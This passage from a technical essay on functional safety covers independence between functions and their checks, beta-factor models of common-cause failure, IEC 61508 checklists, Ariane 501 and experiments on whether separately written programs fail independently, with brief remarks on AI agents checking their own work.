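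NEN concedes that designers can hardly ever remove every physical connection between two items, so it recommends measures to limit their influence on each other. Lines on a circuit board need enough insulation between them, and items on the same board should have separate power supply networks. Designers should limit the temperature inside transformers, because overheating can turn insulation into carbon, which conducts. If the supply voltage leaves its permitted range, a monitor should force the system into its safe state before a hazard can arise. If nothing would reveal a fault in that monitor, the system should have a second monitor.

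The standard gives no comparable list for influences through information and leaves designers to define measures case by case. These influences matter more for an AI agent. If an agent misreads a document and then uses the same reading to check its work, the error affects both the action and the check, even if they run on different computers.

The standard also distinguishes two degrees of physical independence. Items need "primary" independence if their simultaneous failure could be hazardous. A checker attached to one of several main items may need only "secondary" independence, because another main item still protects the system until the fault is detected. Primary independence requires reinforced insulation, while basic insulation is enough for secondary. By this definition, a checker that is the only safeguard for a single item would need primary independence, because nothing else would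 prevent an accident if both failed.

CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026), a catalogue entry for the successor standard, records the result of the formal vote in March 2026 and gives 14 May as the publication date, but still lists the standard as unpublished. In the 2024 draft, the clause on "influences between items" has become "independence of items".

### Three levels of checking in an engine controller

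Function and check can share some parts if another check covers the faults that would disable both. Consider a car in which a computer sets the throttle according to the position of the accelerator pedal. The hazard is acceleration that the driver did not ask for. A designer could arrange the software and its checks in three levels:

1. The main program reads the pedal, calculates how much torque the driver wants from the engine, and sets the throttle.
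2. A separately written program on the same processor calculates the highest torque that the pedal position permits. It estimates the engine's actual torque from other measurements and cuts power to the throttle if the estimate is too high.
3. A separate chip sends the processor test questions. If the answer is wrong, or comes too early or too late, the chip cuts power to the throttle itself.

The torque check can catch a programming mistake in the main program because its calculation is different and much simpler. It cannot be trusted to catch a processor that adds wrongly, since the same error may affect both programs. The question chip can catch that fault if its questions exercise the processor functions the torque check depends on. The chip needs its own clock and its own means of cutting the power, but no information about the engine.

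Both programs still read the same pedal sensor. If it sticks at full acceleration, both will permit full torque, and the processor will still answer every test question correctly. The car therefore needs a second pedal sensor and a comparison between the two.

Software can also remove the separation without any change to the hardware. An operating system divides software into tasks and gives each a share of processor time. If the programmers put throttle control and the torque check in the same task and that task stops, the throttle may stay open at its last position, and the check that should have cut the power will have stopped too. The question chip will not detect this if a different task supplies the answers. To prevent this, the programmers can move the torque check to its own task and make each correct answer depend on a value that only a completed torque check produces.

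The car safety standard ISO 26262 allows designers to divide a safety requirement between independent elements. It grades requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest, where ASIL stands for automotive safety integrity level. According to Microchip, designers can split an ASIL D requirement in three ways:

| One element | The other element |
|---|---|
| ASIL C | ASIL A |
| ASIL B | ASIL B |
| ASIL D | Ordinary quality management |

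The last option lets a designer rely entirely on a checker for safety and develop the main function by ordinary methods. This can save a lot of work when the function is complicated and the check is simple, as with the throttle. But the checker must then be independent of the main function, because the main function wasn't developed to a standard that would make it safe on its own.

### Sufficient independence in IEC 61508

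Under the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, a self-check that isn't separate enough from the safety function counts as safety-related itself, so the manufacturer has to develop it with the same rigour as the function. For a SIL 3 function, even a minor diagnostic routine then needs SIL 3 development methods.

The third edition would give manufacturers a clearer reason to keep a check separate from what it checks, because only a separate check could use the planned one-level allowance in systematic capability.

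How much separation is sufficient? Microchip lists four strategies for hardware:

- Use a different approach to get the same result, such as detecting a dangerous reaction by its temperature as well as its pressure.
- Use different types of equipment, so that a weakness in one product does not affect both channels.
- Avoid common parts and services, such as a power supply, whose failure could make everything fail dangerously.
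- Avoid common procedures for operation, maintenance and testing.

Shared procedures are easy to overlook because they do not appear on a circuit diagram. If a technician calibrates two different pressure sensors against the same faulty gauge, both will give the same wrong reading. Kenexis' *Systematic safety integrity what you need to know*, an article from a safety consultancy, warns that plant owners can introduce systematic failures in many ways when they install a device, even if they follow the manufacturer's safety manual. A manufacturer's evidence of independence is therefore not enough to establish independence in the finished plant.

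The standard sets no single distance or number that counts as sufficient independence. In *Systematic Capability for Elements*, a talk to safety engineers, Reeve (2014) explains that designers must justify independence with a common-cause failure analysis, and that the justification must suit the SIL. The draft third edition adds a binding annex on that analysis. The draft includes steps for tracing how a failure spreads through an architecture and an explicitly incomplete table of possible initiating causes.

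### Combining two elements

Independence can also raise the systematic capability that a designer may claim. If two sufficiently independent elements each have a systematic capability of N, the 2010 edition lets the designer claim N + 1 for the combination. The rule applies only if a systematic fault in one element cannot defeat the safety function without a second systematic fault in the other.

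A checker is independent of the function it checks only for mistakes that the checker can catch. If the specification gives the wrong pressure limit and both use it, that one mistake makes both fail.

Reeve explains that the rule lets a designer add only one level to the lowest capability among the elements, however many there are. Three elements with a capability of 2 therefore reach 3, the same as two would. Combining an element with a capability of 1 and one with a capability of 2 gives only 2, which the better element already had.

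Microchip adds that designers may use an element in this way only once. Otherwise, they could combine pairs, then pairs of pairs, until eight elements with a capability of 1 reached a capability of 4.

This rule is cautious compared with the arithmetic for random failures. If two elements each failed on one demand in 100, and the failures were unrelated, both would fail together on one demand in 10,000. That is an improvement of two SIL bands, but the rule grants only one level. The caution makes sense because design mistakes are not random. Two teams may misunderstand the same sentence in a specification, and experiments with separately written programs have tested this possibility.

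The rule also prevents designers from relying on hardware redundancy alone. Reeve gives an example of three redundant elements:

| | Element 1 | Element 2 | Element 3 | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL allowed by the hardware limits | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Systematic capability | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The hardware limit is SIL 4, two levels above the best element's, but the systematic capability is only 3, one level above the lowest element's. The designer can therefore claim no more than SIL 3 for the subsystem. Microchip's shorthand for the combination rule, "SIL1 + SIL1 = SIL2", can mislead because the rule combines only systematic capabilities. The designer still has to meet the hardware limits and the failure probability for the higher SIL.

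The process industry's version of the rule caused some confusion over whether it required independence. In *HFT and systematic capability in IEC 61508 and IEC 61511*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ricque (2013) questioned a clause in IEC 61511 that allows two devices of capability N to count as N + 1. The part he quoted requires a second systematic fault in the other device but does not specify that this fault must be independent of the first. Squair (2013), replying in the same thread, asked whether the clause implied independence, since he did not think it made sense otherwise. Independence matters here because two copies of the same faulty program technically contain two faults, but the same conditions trigger both.

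### Who judges the claim

Part 1 of IEC 61508 also requires the people who assess a safety claim to be independent. Depending on the stakes, the assessor must be an independent person, department or organisation. An independent person may be a colleague who did not work on the design but may still have the same manager and deadline as the designers. This is a reason to choose an assessor from another department or outside the company when a failure could do more harm.

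Reeve notes that assessing systematic capability requires some qualitative judgement. Two engineers who calculate a PFD from the same data should get the same answer, but they are more likely to disagree about whether two programs are sufficiently different or a review was thorough enough. Reeve contrasts an instructor, who is not independent, with an independent assessor. A safety consultant who has trained a design team and advised it on its watchdog is in the instructor's position, because a critical assessment would also count against the consultant's own advice.

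Independence also matters before the final assessment. Validation tests whether the finished system meets its safety requirements, and either the designers or other people can do it. Reeve shows that the standard's tables list validation by people independent of the design as one mark of highly effective project management. Microchip describes a similar division of labour, in which design teams look for workable solutions and assessment teams look for problems in them.

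The third edition is set to extend these requirements. IEC's draft of Part 1 adds a binding annex with separate tables of minimum independence. One table is for verification, which checks the result of each development stage, one is for validation, and one is for assessment together with audits of whether people followed the planned procedures. A manufacturer would then have to plan for independent people throughout development, not only at certification. Even an outside assessor may have a reason to be lenient, since the manufacturer usually chooses the certification firm and pays its fee.

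## Beta factors: putting a number on shared failures

However carefully designers separate two channels, some failures will still disable both. These are called common-cause failures, and the beta factor (β) is the share of a channel's failures that also disable the other channels. If a controller has 50 undetected dangerous failures per billion hours and β is 10%, then 5 of those failures also disable the identical controller in the other channel.

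The nuclear industry introduced the beta-factor model in 1974, according to Govardhan Rao's thesis *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (Mälardalen University, 2026). It is still the most widely used model of shared failures, largely because it adds only one number to the calculation.

### Two controllers instead of one

Suppose the owner of the example controller installs a second copy, and either one can close the shutdown valve alone. At 90% coverage, each has 50 undetected dangerous failures per billion hours. Technicians test both once a year.

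If the two failed independently, each would have a hidden fault with a probability of about λ_DU × t at time t after a test. The probability that both had one would be the square of that. Averaged over the interval τ between tests, it is:

(1/τ) ∫₀^τ (λ_DU × t)² dt = (λ_DU × τ)² / 3

Shared failures behave like the failures of a single channel with the rate β × λ_DU, so they contribute β × λ_DU × τ / 2. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, add the two terms:

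PFD ≈ [(1 − β) × λ_DU × τ]² / 3 + β × λ_DU × τ / 2

For the two controllers, again neglecting the repair of detected faults, this gives:

| β | Independent failures | Shared failures | PFD | Improvement over one controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 3,400 times |
| 1% | 6.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 97 times |
| 5% | 5.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 20 times |
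| 10% | 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 times |

At a β of 10%, shared failures contribute more than 400 times as much as independent ones. The improvement from the second controller is then close to 1/β, so the designer gains much more by reducing β than by making each controller slightly more reliable.

The first row shows the result when an analyst leaves out shared failures. Hauge and colleagues warn in their handbook that uncritical calculation can produce extremely good but highly unrealistic figures. IEC 61508 also limits such claims. The draft of Part 6 for the third edition (IEC, 2025) gives 10⁻⁵ as the lowest PFD target for a single safety system that rarely acts, which is about 150 times the figure in the first row.

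The basic model assumes that a shared cause disables every channel. If two of three controllers must agree before the valve closes, the failure of any of three pairs would block the shutdown, so the independent term triples while the shared term stays the same. If any one of the three could close the valve alone, the shared term would still be unchanged, so on this model the third controller would bring almost no benefit. In practice, a shared cause may disable two channels and leave the third working. The Norwegian method therefore multiplies β by a factor that depends on the number of channels and how many must work, and IEC's draft has a similar table for larger groups.

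Owners can reduce the shared term by testing the two controllers at different times. If technicians test one in January and the other in July, they can discover a shared failure every six months instead of every twelve. This halves the shared term, to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ at a β of 10%, provided they inspect the second controller as soon as they find a fault in the first. *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023), a technical note from The 61508 Association, includes staggered tests in its formulas. It also uses a separate common-cause factor for the faults that proof tests miss.

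Because β is a ratio, a higher value does not always mean a more dangerous design. Suppose the manufacturer halves the controller's 45 independent failures per billion hours but leaves the 5 shared ones unchanged. β rises from 10% to 18%, even though the pair is slightly safer.

### Scoring a design with the checklist

Few manufacturers have enough failure records to measure β for a new product. Annex D of IEC 61508-6 offers a checklist instead. Like the rest of Part 6, it is guidance, and it covers only hardware-related failures. Rausand and Lundteigen count 37 questions:

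| Subject | Questions |
|---|---|
| Separation of the channels | 5 |
| Diversity and redundancy | 9 |
| Complexity, maturity and experience | 6 |
| Analysis and feedback from failures | 3 |
| Procedures and human interface | 8 |
| Competence, training and safety culture | 2 |
| Environmental control | 3 |
| Environmental testing | 1 |

The analyst answers yes or no, and each yes earns points in two columns, X and Y. A table converts the total into β, which lies between 0.5% and 5% for controllers and between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves. For the pair of controllers, the best and worst results differ by a factor of ten, the width of one SIL band.

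*A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024) extends the list to 70 questions. The questions include whether the signal cables of the channels run separately at all positions, whether different people maintain each channel at different times, and whether the designers have had training in common-cause failures.

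Points in such lists do not rise in proportion to distance. In one column of *Scoring Criteria for BETAPLUS Common Cause Model*, a related checklist in the textbook *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk*, channels earn up to 85 points for being on separate circuit boards, up to 90 for separate racks, and up to 95 for separate rooms or buildings. Separate boards account for most of the credit, although a fire could still destroy two boards in the same rack.

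### A separate beta for detected failures

A shared cause can disable both channels at once or at different times. Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish a shock, such as a lightning strike, from stress that builds up, such as heat or vibration. If the cooling in a cabinet fails, one controller may break down on Monday and the other on Thursday. A self-check that runs every minute would detect the first failure on Monday, giving staff three days to restore the cooling before the second. If a voltage surge destroys both controllers at once, staff have no time to prevent the second failure.

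IEC 61508 therefore allows a second, usually lower factor, β_D, for failures that the self-checks detect. The checklist gives two scores:

- Score for β: X + Y
- Score for β_D: X × (Z + 1) + Y

A higher score means a lower factor. Z comes from a table and depends on how often the self-checks run and how much they cover. Suppose a design earns 30 points in column X and 20 in column Y. Its score for β is 30 + 20, or 50. If Z is 2, its score for β_D is 30 × (2 + 1) + 20, or 110. If Z is 0, because the self-checks run too rarely or cover too little, both scores are 50 and β_D is no lower than β.

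The combined rate of shared dangerous failures is β × λ_DU + β_D × λ_DD. With a β of 10% and a β_D of 5%, the pair of controllers has 5 undetected and 22.5 detected shared failures per billion hours. The detected failures are more frequent but normally much shorter. If the plant keeps running during repairs, they add only 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ to the PFD when a repair takes eight hours, but 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ when it takes 30 days, which is almost as much as the undetected failures add.

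Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, found that plants normally corrected detected dangerous failures within a few days, but in several cases took weeks. A slow response also weakens the argument for a lower β_D, because an alarm helps only if someone acts on it in time.

### How well founded the scores are

The checklist's predecessors relied on judgement. A method Humphreys proposed in 1987 rates eight factors from "a" (worst) to "e" (best). The analyst adds the weights assigned to those ratings and divides by 50,000 to get β, which ranges from 0.1% for the best possible design to 30% for the worst. Experts chose all the weights and gave the largest to operating procedures, whereas 20 of the 37 questions in IEC 61508 concern physical design.

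Govardhan Rao and colleagues found no explanation in the standard of how points were assigned to the questions. Rausand and Lundteigen call the scores somewhat arbitrary and some of the questions ambiguous. One is whether all components are "conservatively rated", which even the designers may find hard to answer. The checklist gives a lot of credit for diversity, but some industries avoid diverse equipment because technicians who maintain several kinds may make more mistakes.

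The conversion from points to β is also coarse. Several answers usually have to improve before the score reaches the next step, so an owner who improves the separation between two channels may see no change in β, even though the improvement may well prevent accidents.

Hauge, Hoem and colleagues compared the usual assumptions with experience. Together with plant staff, they reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations and looked for failures with a common cause:

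| Equipment | Undetected dangerous failures | Of these, in shared events | β they suggest | β in the 2013 Norwegian handbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 12% | 5% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 20% | 5% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 15% | 7% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 15% | 6% |

All the suggested values are above 10%, the highest β that the IEC checklist can give. In one case, eleven fail-open valves had been installed where fail-closed valves were needed. In another, six fire dampers on the same air inlet failed a test, and the same six failed again two years later. The maintenance records gave no clear cause for the first failure, and nobody investigated further after the second.

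The β values depend heavily on how one counts the failures. For level transmitters, the researchers found 54 failures, of which 13 belonged to three shared events involving nine, two and two devices. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a β of 24%. Treating each event as the failure of one pair gives 6 out of 47, or 13%. A third method, which assumes that the transmitters work in groups of nine, gives 18%. The researchers settled on 15% for all process transmitters.

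Some of their choices probably raise the estimates. They counted valves that failed together even when the valves belonged to different safety functions, and they included design and installation mistakes, which the probability calculation for random hardware failures is supposed to exclude. But they left out related failures found in different test periods, which probably lowers the estimates. The results also varied widely between sites. For shutdown valves, β ranged from 5% to 40%, and some sites had no shared failures for certain equipment.

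That spread can decide which SIL a design reaches. The shutdown valves in the study had an undetected dangerous failure about once every ten years. For a pair of such valves with yearly tests, where either can stop the flow, the formula gives:

| β | PFD | SIL band |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0052 | SIL 2 |
| 12% | 0.0083 | SIL 2 |
| 40% | 0.021 | SIL 1 |

In more than half of the valve failures, the valve closed too slowly, so the PFD would be lower where slow closure does no harm.

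Govardhan Rao, by contrast, concludes that the checklist often overestimates β and leads companies to add unnecessary and costly safety features. The thesis also finds that operational problems such as maintenance errors are the main cause of shared failures in railway records, while the standard concentrates on design. Govardhan Rao's 2024 paper lists an affiliation with the train maker Alstom, which uses the checklist and would benefit from lower estimates. But the disagreement may reflect the different conditions that railway signalling and offshore valves face. The Norwegian study excluded controllers for lack of usable records, so it cannot show whether a range of 0.5% to 5% is right for them.

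The 70-question method is meant to be easier to adapt. It groups the questions into ten defences and gives each defence 1 point for high support, 5 for medium and 10 for low. It then divides the total by 100 and multiplies by a maximum β of 10%, 20% or 30%, depending on the company's safety culture. In the worked example, a pressure protection system scores 56 points in a company with a strong safety culture, which gives a β of 5.6%. The same score would give 16.8% in a company with a poor safety culture. The method makes the influence of management visible, but the points and the three maximum values still come from judgement.

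### Two channels on one board or chip

The checklist was designed for separate equipment, so some of its questions, such as whether the channels are in separate cabinets, make little sense for two processors on the same chip. These processors also share more causes of failure, so the second channel brings less benefit. If a quarter of one channel's failures also disabled the other, adding the second channel would improve the PFD only about fourfold.

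The 2010 edition covers chips in annexes to Part 2, and in the third edition IEC moves this material to a separate document, IEC 61508-2-1. The draft of Part 6 adds one method for estimating β for redundant devices on a circuit board and another for complex semiconductors. Together with the new binding requirements on common-cause analysis in Part 2, these methods would give designers something more specific than a checklist for whole systems.

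### When a failure also blinds the self-check

The beta factor describes two channels that do the same job. A similar calculation works for a function and its self-check, but it is an illustration based on the definition of diagnostic coverage, not a method from IEC 61508.

Let DC be the coverage of the self-check while it works, and let c be the share of the function's dangerous failures that also disable the check. A failed clock that stops both the processor and its watchdog is one example. The check detects none of these failures. Of the remaining share, 1 − c, it detects the fraction DC. The effective coverage is therefore:

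DC_eff = DC × (1 − c)

For the example element, with 500 dangerous failures per billion hours and a nominal coverage of 99%:

| Share of failures that also blind the check (c) | Effective coverage | Undetected dangerous failures (per billion hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 5 |
| 1% | 98% | 10 |
| 5% | 94% | 30 |
| 9.1% | 90% | 50 |
| 20% | 79% | 104 |

If only one dangerous failure in a hundred also stops the check from detecting it, the number of undetected failures doubles. Effective coverage stays above 90% only if c is below 1 − 0.90/0.99, or about 9%.

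At a c of 5%, halving c would prevent more undetected failures than raising the nominal coverage from 99% to 99.9%. The higher coverage would cut undetected failures from about 30 to 25 per billion hours, while halving c instead would cut them to about 17. Even a perfect check would miss the 5% of failures that disable it, so a checker that shares a lot with the function, such as an AI agent reviewing its own work, cannot make up for the overlap by being more thorough.

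An analyst should apply the factor 1 − c only if the nominal coverage does not already account for these failures. If the FMEDA already marks a clock failure as undetected because the watchdog uses the same clock, applying the factor would count that failure twice. The draft of Part 6 has a new annex with three ways to include failures of the diagnostic function in the probability calculation, so IEC does not prescribe a single method for such cases.

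Fault injection can provide evidence about c. By the same reasoning as for coverage, if engineers inject 32 randomly chosen dangerous faults and none blinds the check, they can conclude with 95% confidence that c is below 9.1%. To show that c is below 1%, they need 299 such faults. To be representative, the sample must include faults in the clock, the power supply and other shared parts.

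## Design faults and self-checking software

The beta factor, like diagnostic coverage and SFF, describes parts that break. Suppose nothing breaks, but a programmer typed a pressure limit of 100 bar where the specification calls for 10. Every controller of that model will leave its shutdown valve open at 50 bar, while still passing its memory test, resetting its watchdog on time and returning the right checksum.

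### Why the ratios leave out software mistakes

Diagnostic coverage is a ratio of two failure rates. To include the wrong limit in an FMEDA, the analyst would need its failure rate per billion hours, and it has none. The mistake is either in the program or not, and hours of operation do not make it more likely to appear. How often it does harm depends on how often the plant's vessel passes 10 bar, which the manufacturer cannot know when it writes the data sheet.

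A self-check therefore earns no coverage for the design mistakes it catches, and a controller with 99% coverage may detect none of them.

According to the introduction to IEC's 2025 draft of Part 3, the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". A manufacturer that has fulfilled all the standard's requirements may nevertheless treat the numerical target for a safety function as met. Design mistakes therefore add nothing to the calculated PFD, a convention that rests on confidence in the development methods.

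### Ariane 501

The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, in June 1996, shows what can happen when designers treat every fault as random. Two identical computers, one active and one backup, measured the rocket's position and movement. Both ran the same program, which engineers had reused from Ariane 4.

One routine converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, and the value became too large. The backup computer failed first, and the active one failed in the same way less than a tenth of a second later. The active computer then sent diagnostic data, which the main flight computer processed as real measurements. The flight computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they could go, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence.

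The self-check worked in that each computer detected the error, reported it and shut down, which is the right response when one processor breaks and its backup still works. The inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced this response to the Ariane programme's habit of designing only for random hardware failures. It recommended that such equipment keep sending its best estimate instead of stopping. For this fault β was 100%, and separating the cables would not have lowered it.

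### Grading the methods

Part 3 of IEC 61508 deals with software by grading development methods. Its tables list techniques for each stage of development and rate each one at each SIL as highly recommended, recommended, neutral or not recommended. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique, or uses one that is not recommended, has to justify the choice.

The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010*, a guide for software assessors, turns many of these grades into requirements. Several of those for software architecture concern programs that check themselves or each other:

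| Technique | What it does | SILs at which the guide requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Fault detection | Looks for wrong states while the program runs | 3 and 4 |
| Graceful degradation | Drops less important functions to keep the vital ones | 3 and 4 |
| Error-detecting codes | Reveal corrupted data | 4 |
| Failure assertions | State conditions that must hold, and react if they do not | 4 |
| Diverse programming | Has separate teams write versions of the same program | 4 |

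The Association considers these techniques useful at lower levels too. At every SIL, it also expects the software to monitor its own control flow (the order in which its steps run) and data flow, to a degree that suits the level, and to act on the results. Assertions must stay in the delivered product and should catch states the designers believe impossible.

An assertion that the pressure limit lies between 5 and 20 bar would have caught the typing error. It would not have helped if the programmer had misread the specification, because the same person would probably have written an assertion with a range around 100 bar.

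A diverse monitor is a separate program that checks whether the main program stays within safe limits. Part 3 lists monitors on the same computer and on a separate computer as different techniques. For programs that share a computer, the draft third edition has an annex on separating them in space, so neither can alter the other's memory, and in time, so neither can use up the other's share of the processor.

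The standard also has an informal scale for how rigorously a developer applies a technique:

| Rigour | Basis for confidence | Minimum for |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Judgement, with few or no objective criteria for acceptance | SIL 1 and SIL 2 |
| R2 | Objective criteria, such as tests with measured coverage | SIL 3, where available |
| R3 | Systematic reasoning, such as a formal proof | SIL 4, or the highest rigour available |

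The Association rates an independent monitor on the same computer as R2. These grades rank methods by how convincing they are, but nobody can use them to calculate how many mistakes remain. A software self-check therefore helps a developer comply with a table and supports the claimed systematic capability, but it does not receive a measured figure like the controller's 90%.

#### The entry on artificial intelligence

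The same set of techniques includes "artificial intelligence – fault correction". Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* reports that the 2010 edition is neutral on AI at SIL 1 and does not recommend it at higher levels. This is less strict than Lundteigen's reading that the edition does not permit AI in safety functions, since a developer may still try to justify a technique that is not recommended. Analog Devices lists complexity as a main objection and adds that safety engineers find it hard to accept equipment whose behaviour they cannot predict.

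Analog Devices applies the entry to AI in general, but the entry's title concerns AI that corrects faults, which is close to what a self-monitoring agent does. The guidance in Part 7 is more favorable and describes AI as an efficient aid to supervision in diverse channels.

IEC's draft of Part 3 covers AI only by referring to outside guidance, so the entry will probably disappear. The European railway software standard has a similar entry. CENELEC plans an amendment to explain that this entry is meant for safety-related functions and does not strictly apply to support tools.

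### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Diverse programming depends on different teams making different mistakes. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that engineers generally accept that worn hardware parts fail independently, but treats the independence of design faults as an open question on which the benefit of redundancy depends.

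Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately fail independently. They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for part of an anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests.

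They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the 241 results from each run with those of a trusted reference program. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs.

If the programs fail independently and program i fails with probability pᵢ, the chance that none fails on a given test is:

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

The chance P₁ that exactly one fails is the sum of P₀ × pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ) over all the programs. The chance that more than one fails is:

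P_more = 1 − P₀ − P₁

With the measured failure rates, P_more is about 0.000127, so about 127 of the million tests should have defeated more than one program. The actual number was 1,255. To judge whether chance could explain the gap, Knight and Leveson calculated:

z = (K − n × P_more) / √(n × P_more × (1 − P_more))

Here n is the number of tests and K is the number on which more than one program failed. The result was 100.51, and a value above 2.33 was enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

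Their published counts also allow a calculation of how much extra programs would have helped, averaged over all possible pairs and trios:

| Arrangement | Failures per million tests if independent | Actual failures per million tests |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 702 | 702 |
| Two programs, both fail | 0.4 | 13 |
| Three programs, at least two fail | 1.1 | 37 |

A second program was still worthwhile, because the two programs in a pair failed together about 54 times less often than a single program failed. If the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been about 1,900. In the terms of the previous section, β averaged 1.8%, which is within the range the IEC checklist allows for controllers.

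But the average hides pairs for which the second program was useless as a backup. Program 8 failed on 323 tests, and program 20, written at the other university, failed on every one of them. On all 71 tests that program 7 failed, programs 12 and 14 failed as well, so a majority vote among the three would not have corrected any of program 7's failures. A developer who commissions two programs cannot tell beforehand which kind of pair will result. (Comparing two wrong programs can still raise an alarm if their answers differ, and these counts do not show how often that happened.)

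The researchers found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. One concerned whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, and people tend to make mistakes in the same places even when the specification is not at fault, as it was not here.

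Knight and Leveson acknowledge the experiment's limits. It covered one application, the programs had at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the students had less than a year's experience outside their degrees. However, the student with the most experience of real-time systems also produced several faults that appeared in other programs. Knight and Leveson concluded that developers should not count on the reliability predicted by assuming that versions fail independently, but they did not reject multiple versions altogether.

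Some proponents of the method attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later found that minor differences in the development environment would probably do little to prevent such shared failures.

The cost of writing several versions once limited the method's use. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to produce, and that people have begun to experiment with many versions of one specification. These cheaper versions are not necessarily more diverse. Even students at two different universities forgot the same angle, and versions from a single model may well share more mistakes than theirs did.

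### Self-checks written by programmers

Voting among program versions compares only their final results, while a check inside a program can also examine intermediate steps. Leveson, Cha, Knight and Shimeall (1990) studied such checks in *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection*. Each of 24 programmers wrote checks for an aerospace application from its specification alone, then added checks to an existing program after studying its code. The researchers ran the modified programs and compared the errors the checks detected with those detected by voting.

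The programmers' checks varied greatly in effectiveness. Some could have caught an error but were in the wrong place, and many reported errors that did not exist. Checks based only on the specification were generally less effective than a combination of specification-based and code-based checks. However, the self-checks revealed faults that a vote among 28 versions had missed across a million inputs, because they had access to the programs' internal state.

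These results make it hard to imagine a table of coverage ceilings for software self-checks. A march test finds much the same memory faults whoever programs it, so IEC can assign it a ceiling. But the value of an assertion depends on whether its author thought of the right condition and put it in the right place. A percentage measured against known faults would also leave out undiscovered faults, which this study shows even heavily tested programs can contain.

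### Can software have a failure probability?

Some engineers hold that a program has no failure probability. Given the same input and internal state, it does the same thing every time, so it either always fails or always succeeds.

Others reply that the inputs arrive unpredictably. Knight and Leveson drew their test inputs at random, and their worst program failed on 9,656 out of a million. Its chance of failing on the next random input was therefore about 1 in 104, even though nothing in the program was random.

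The second view is more convincing, but the probability it provides applies to a program in a particular use. Ariane 5's conversion routine had flown on Ariane 4 without this failure, but it failed on its first Ariane 5 flight. Its record on Ariane 4 was no evidence of how it would behave at speeds that Ariane 4 never reached.

IEC's phrase "in general" leaves room for exceptions, and the standard makes one for existing software with a record of use. Annex D of Part 7 offers a statistical method. The test inputs must be distributed like the demands in real use, the runs must be independent of one another, and the testers must be able to recognise every failure. If no failure occurs, the calculation is the same as for fault injection. To show with 95% confidence that the software meets the least strict end of each SIL band, testers need approximately:

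| Level | Demands without a failure (rare use) | Hours without a failure (frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 30 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 300 | 3 million (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | 3,000 | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| SIL 4 | 30,000 | 300 million (34,000 years) |

A test laboratory can run 3,000 realistic demands on a shutdown function. For continuous use, the hours have to come from many copies in service. The 61508 Association requires a manufacturer who takes this route to compare its result with the SIL figures and give a confidence estimate. The manufacturer also has to count the copies customers actually use, excluding blocks of untraceable licences, correct for unreported failures, and justify combining the records of different releases. Software that changes every few weeks can hardly qualify by this route.

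Testing becomes impractical at higher levels of reliability. A common target for catastrophic failures in aircraft is less than one per billion hours. Demonstrating this would take three billion failure-free hours, or 342 years with a thousand copies running at once. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no statistical method can reduce the testing to a practical length.

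Butler and Finelli reject the approach of testing two versions to a modest level and multiplying their failure probabilities, because it assumes that the versions fail independently. No experiment can confirm that assumption at such low failure rates, and they find the arguments for accepting it without experimental evidence too weak.

### A monitor simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*, found a case in which multiplication is valid. Channel A is complex and fails on a random demand with probability p_A. Channel B is a monitor so simple that it may contain no design faults at all. The probability that it does contain one that could make it fail is p_B. If either channel can keep the system safe alone, then:

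Probability that the system fails on a demand ≤ p_A × p_B

The argument runs as follows:

1. If B is perfect, the system does not fail, whatever A does.
2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails on every demand that defeats A.
3. The system then fails only if B is imperfect and A fails on the demand.
4. For someone who knows p_A, learning that B is imperfect does not change the chance that A will fail on the next demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

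The last step does not work for two ordinary channels. If B fails on a demand, that suggests the demand is hard, which makes it more likely that A has failed too. Knight and Leveson's programs behaved this way. By contrast, imperfection is a property of B as a whole, so knowing that B is imperfect gives no information about a single demand.

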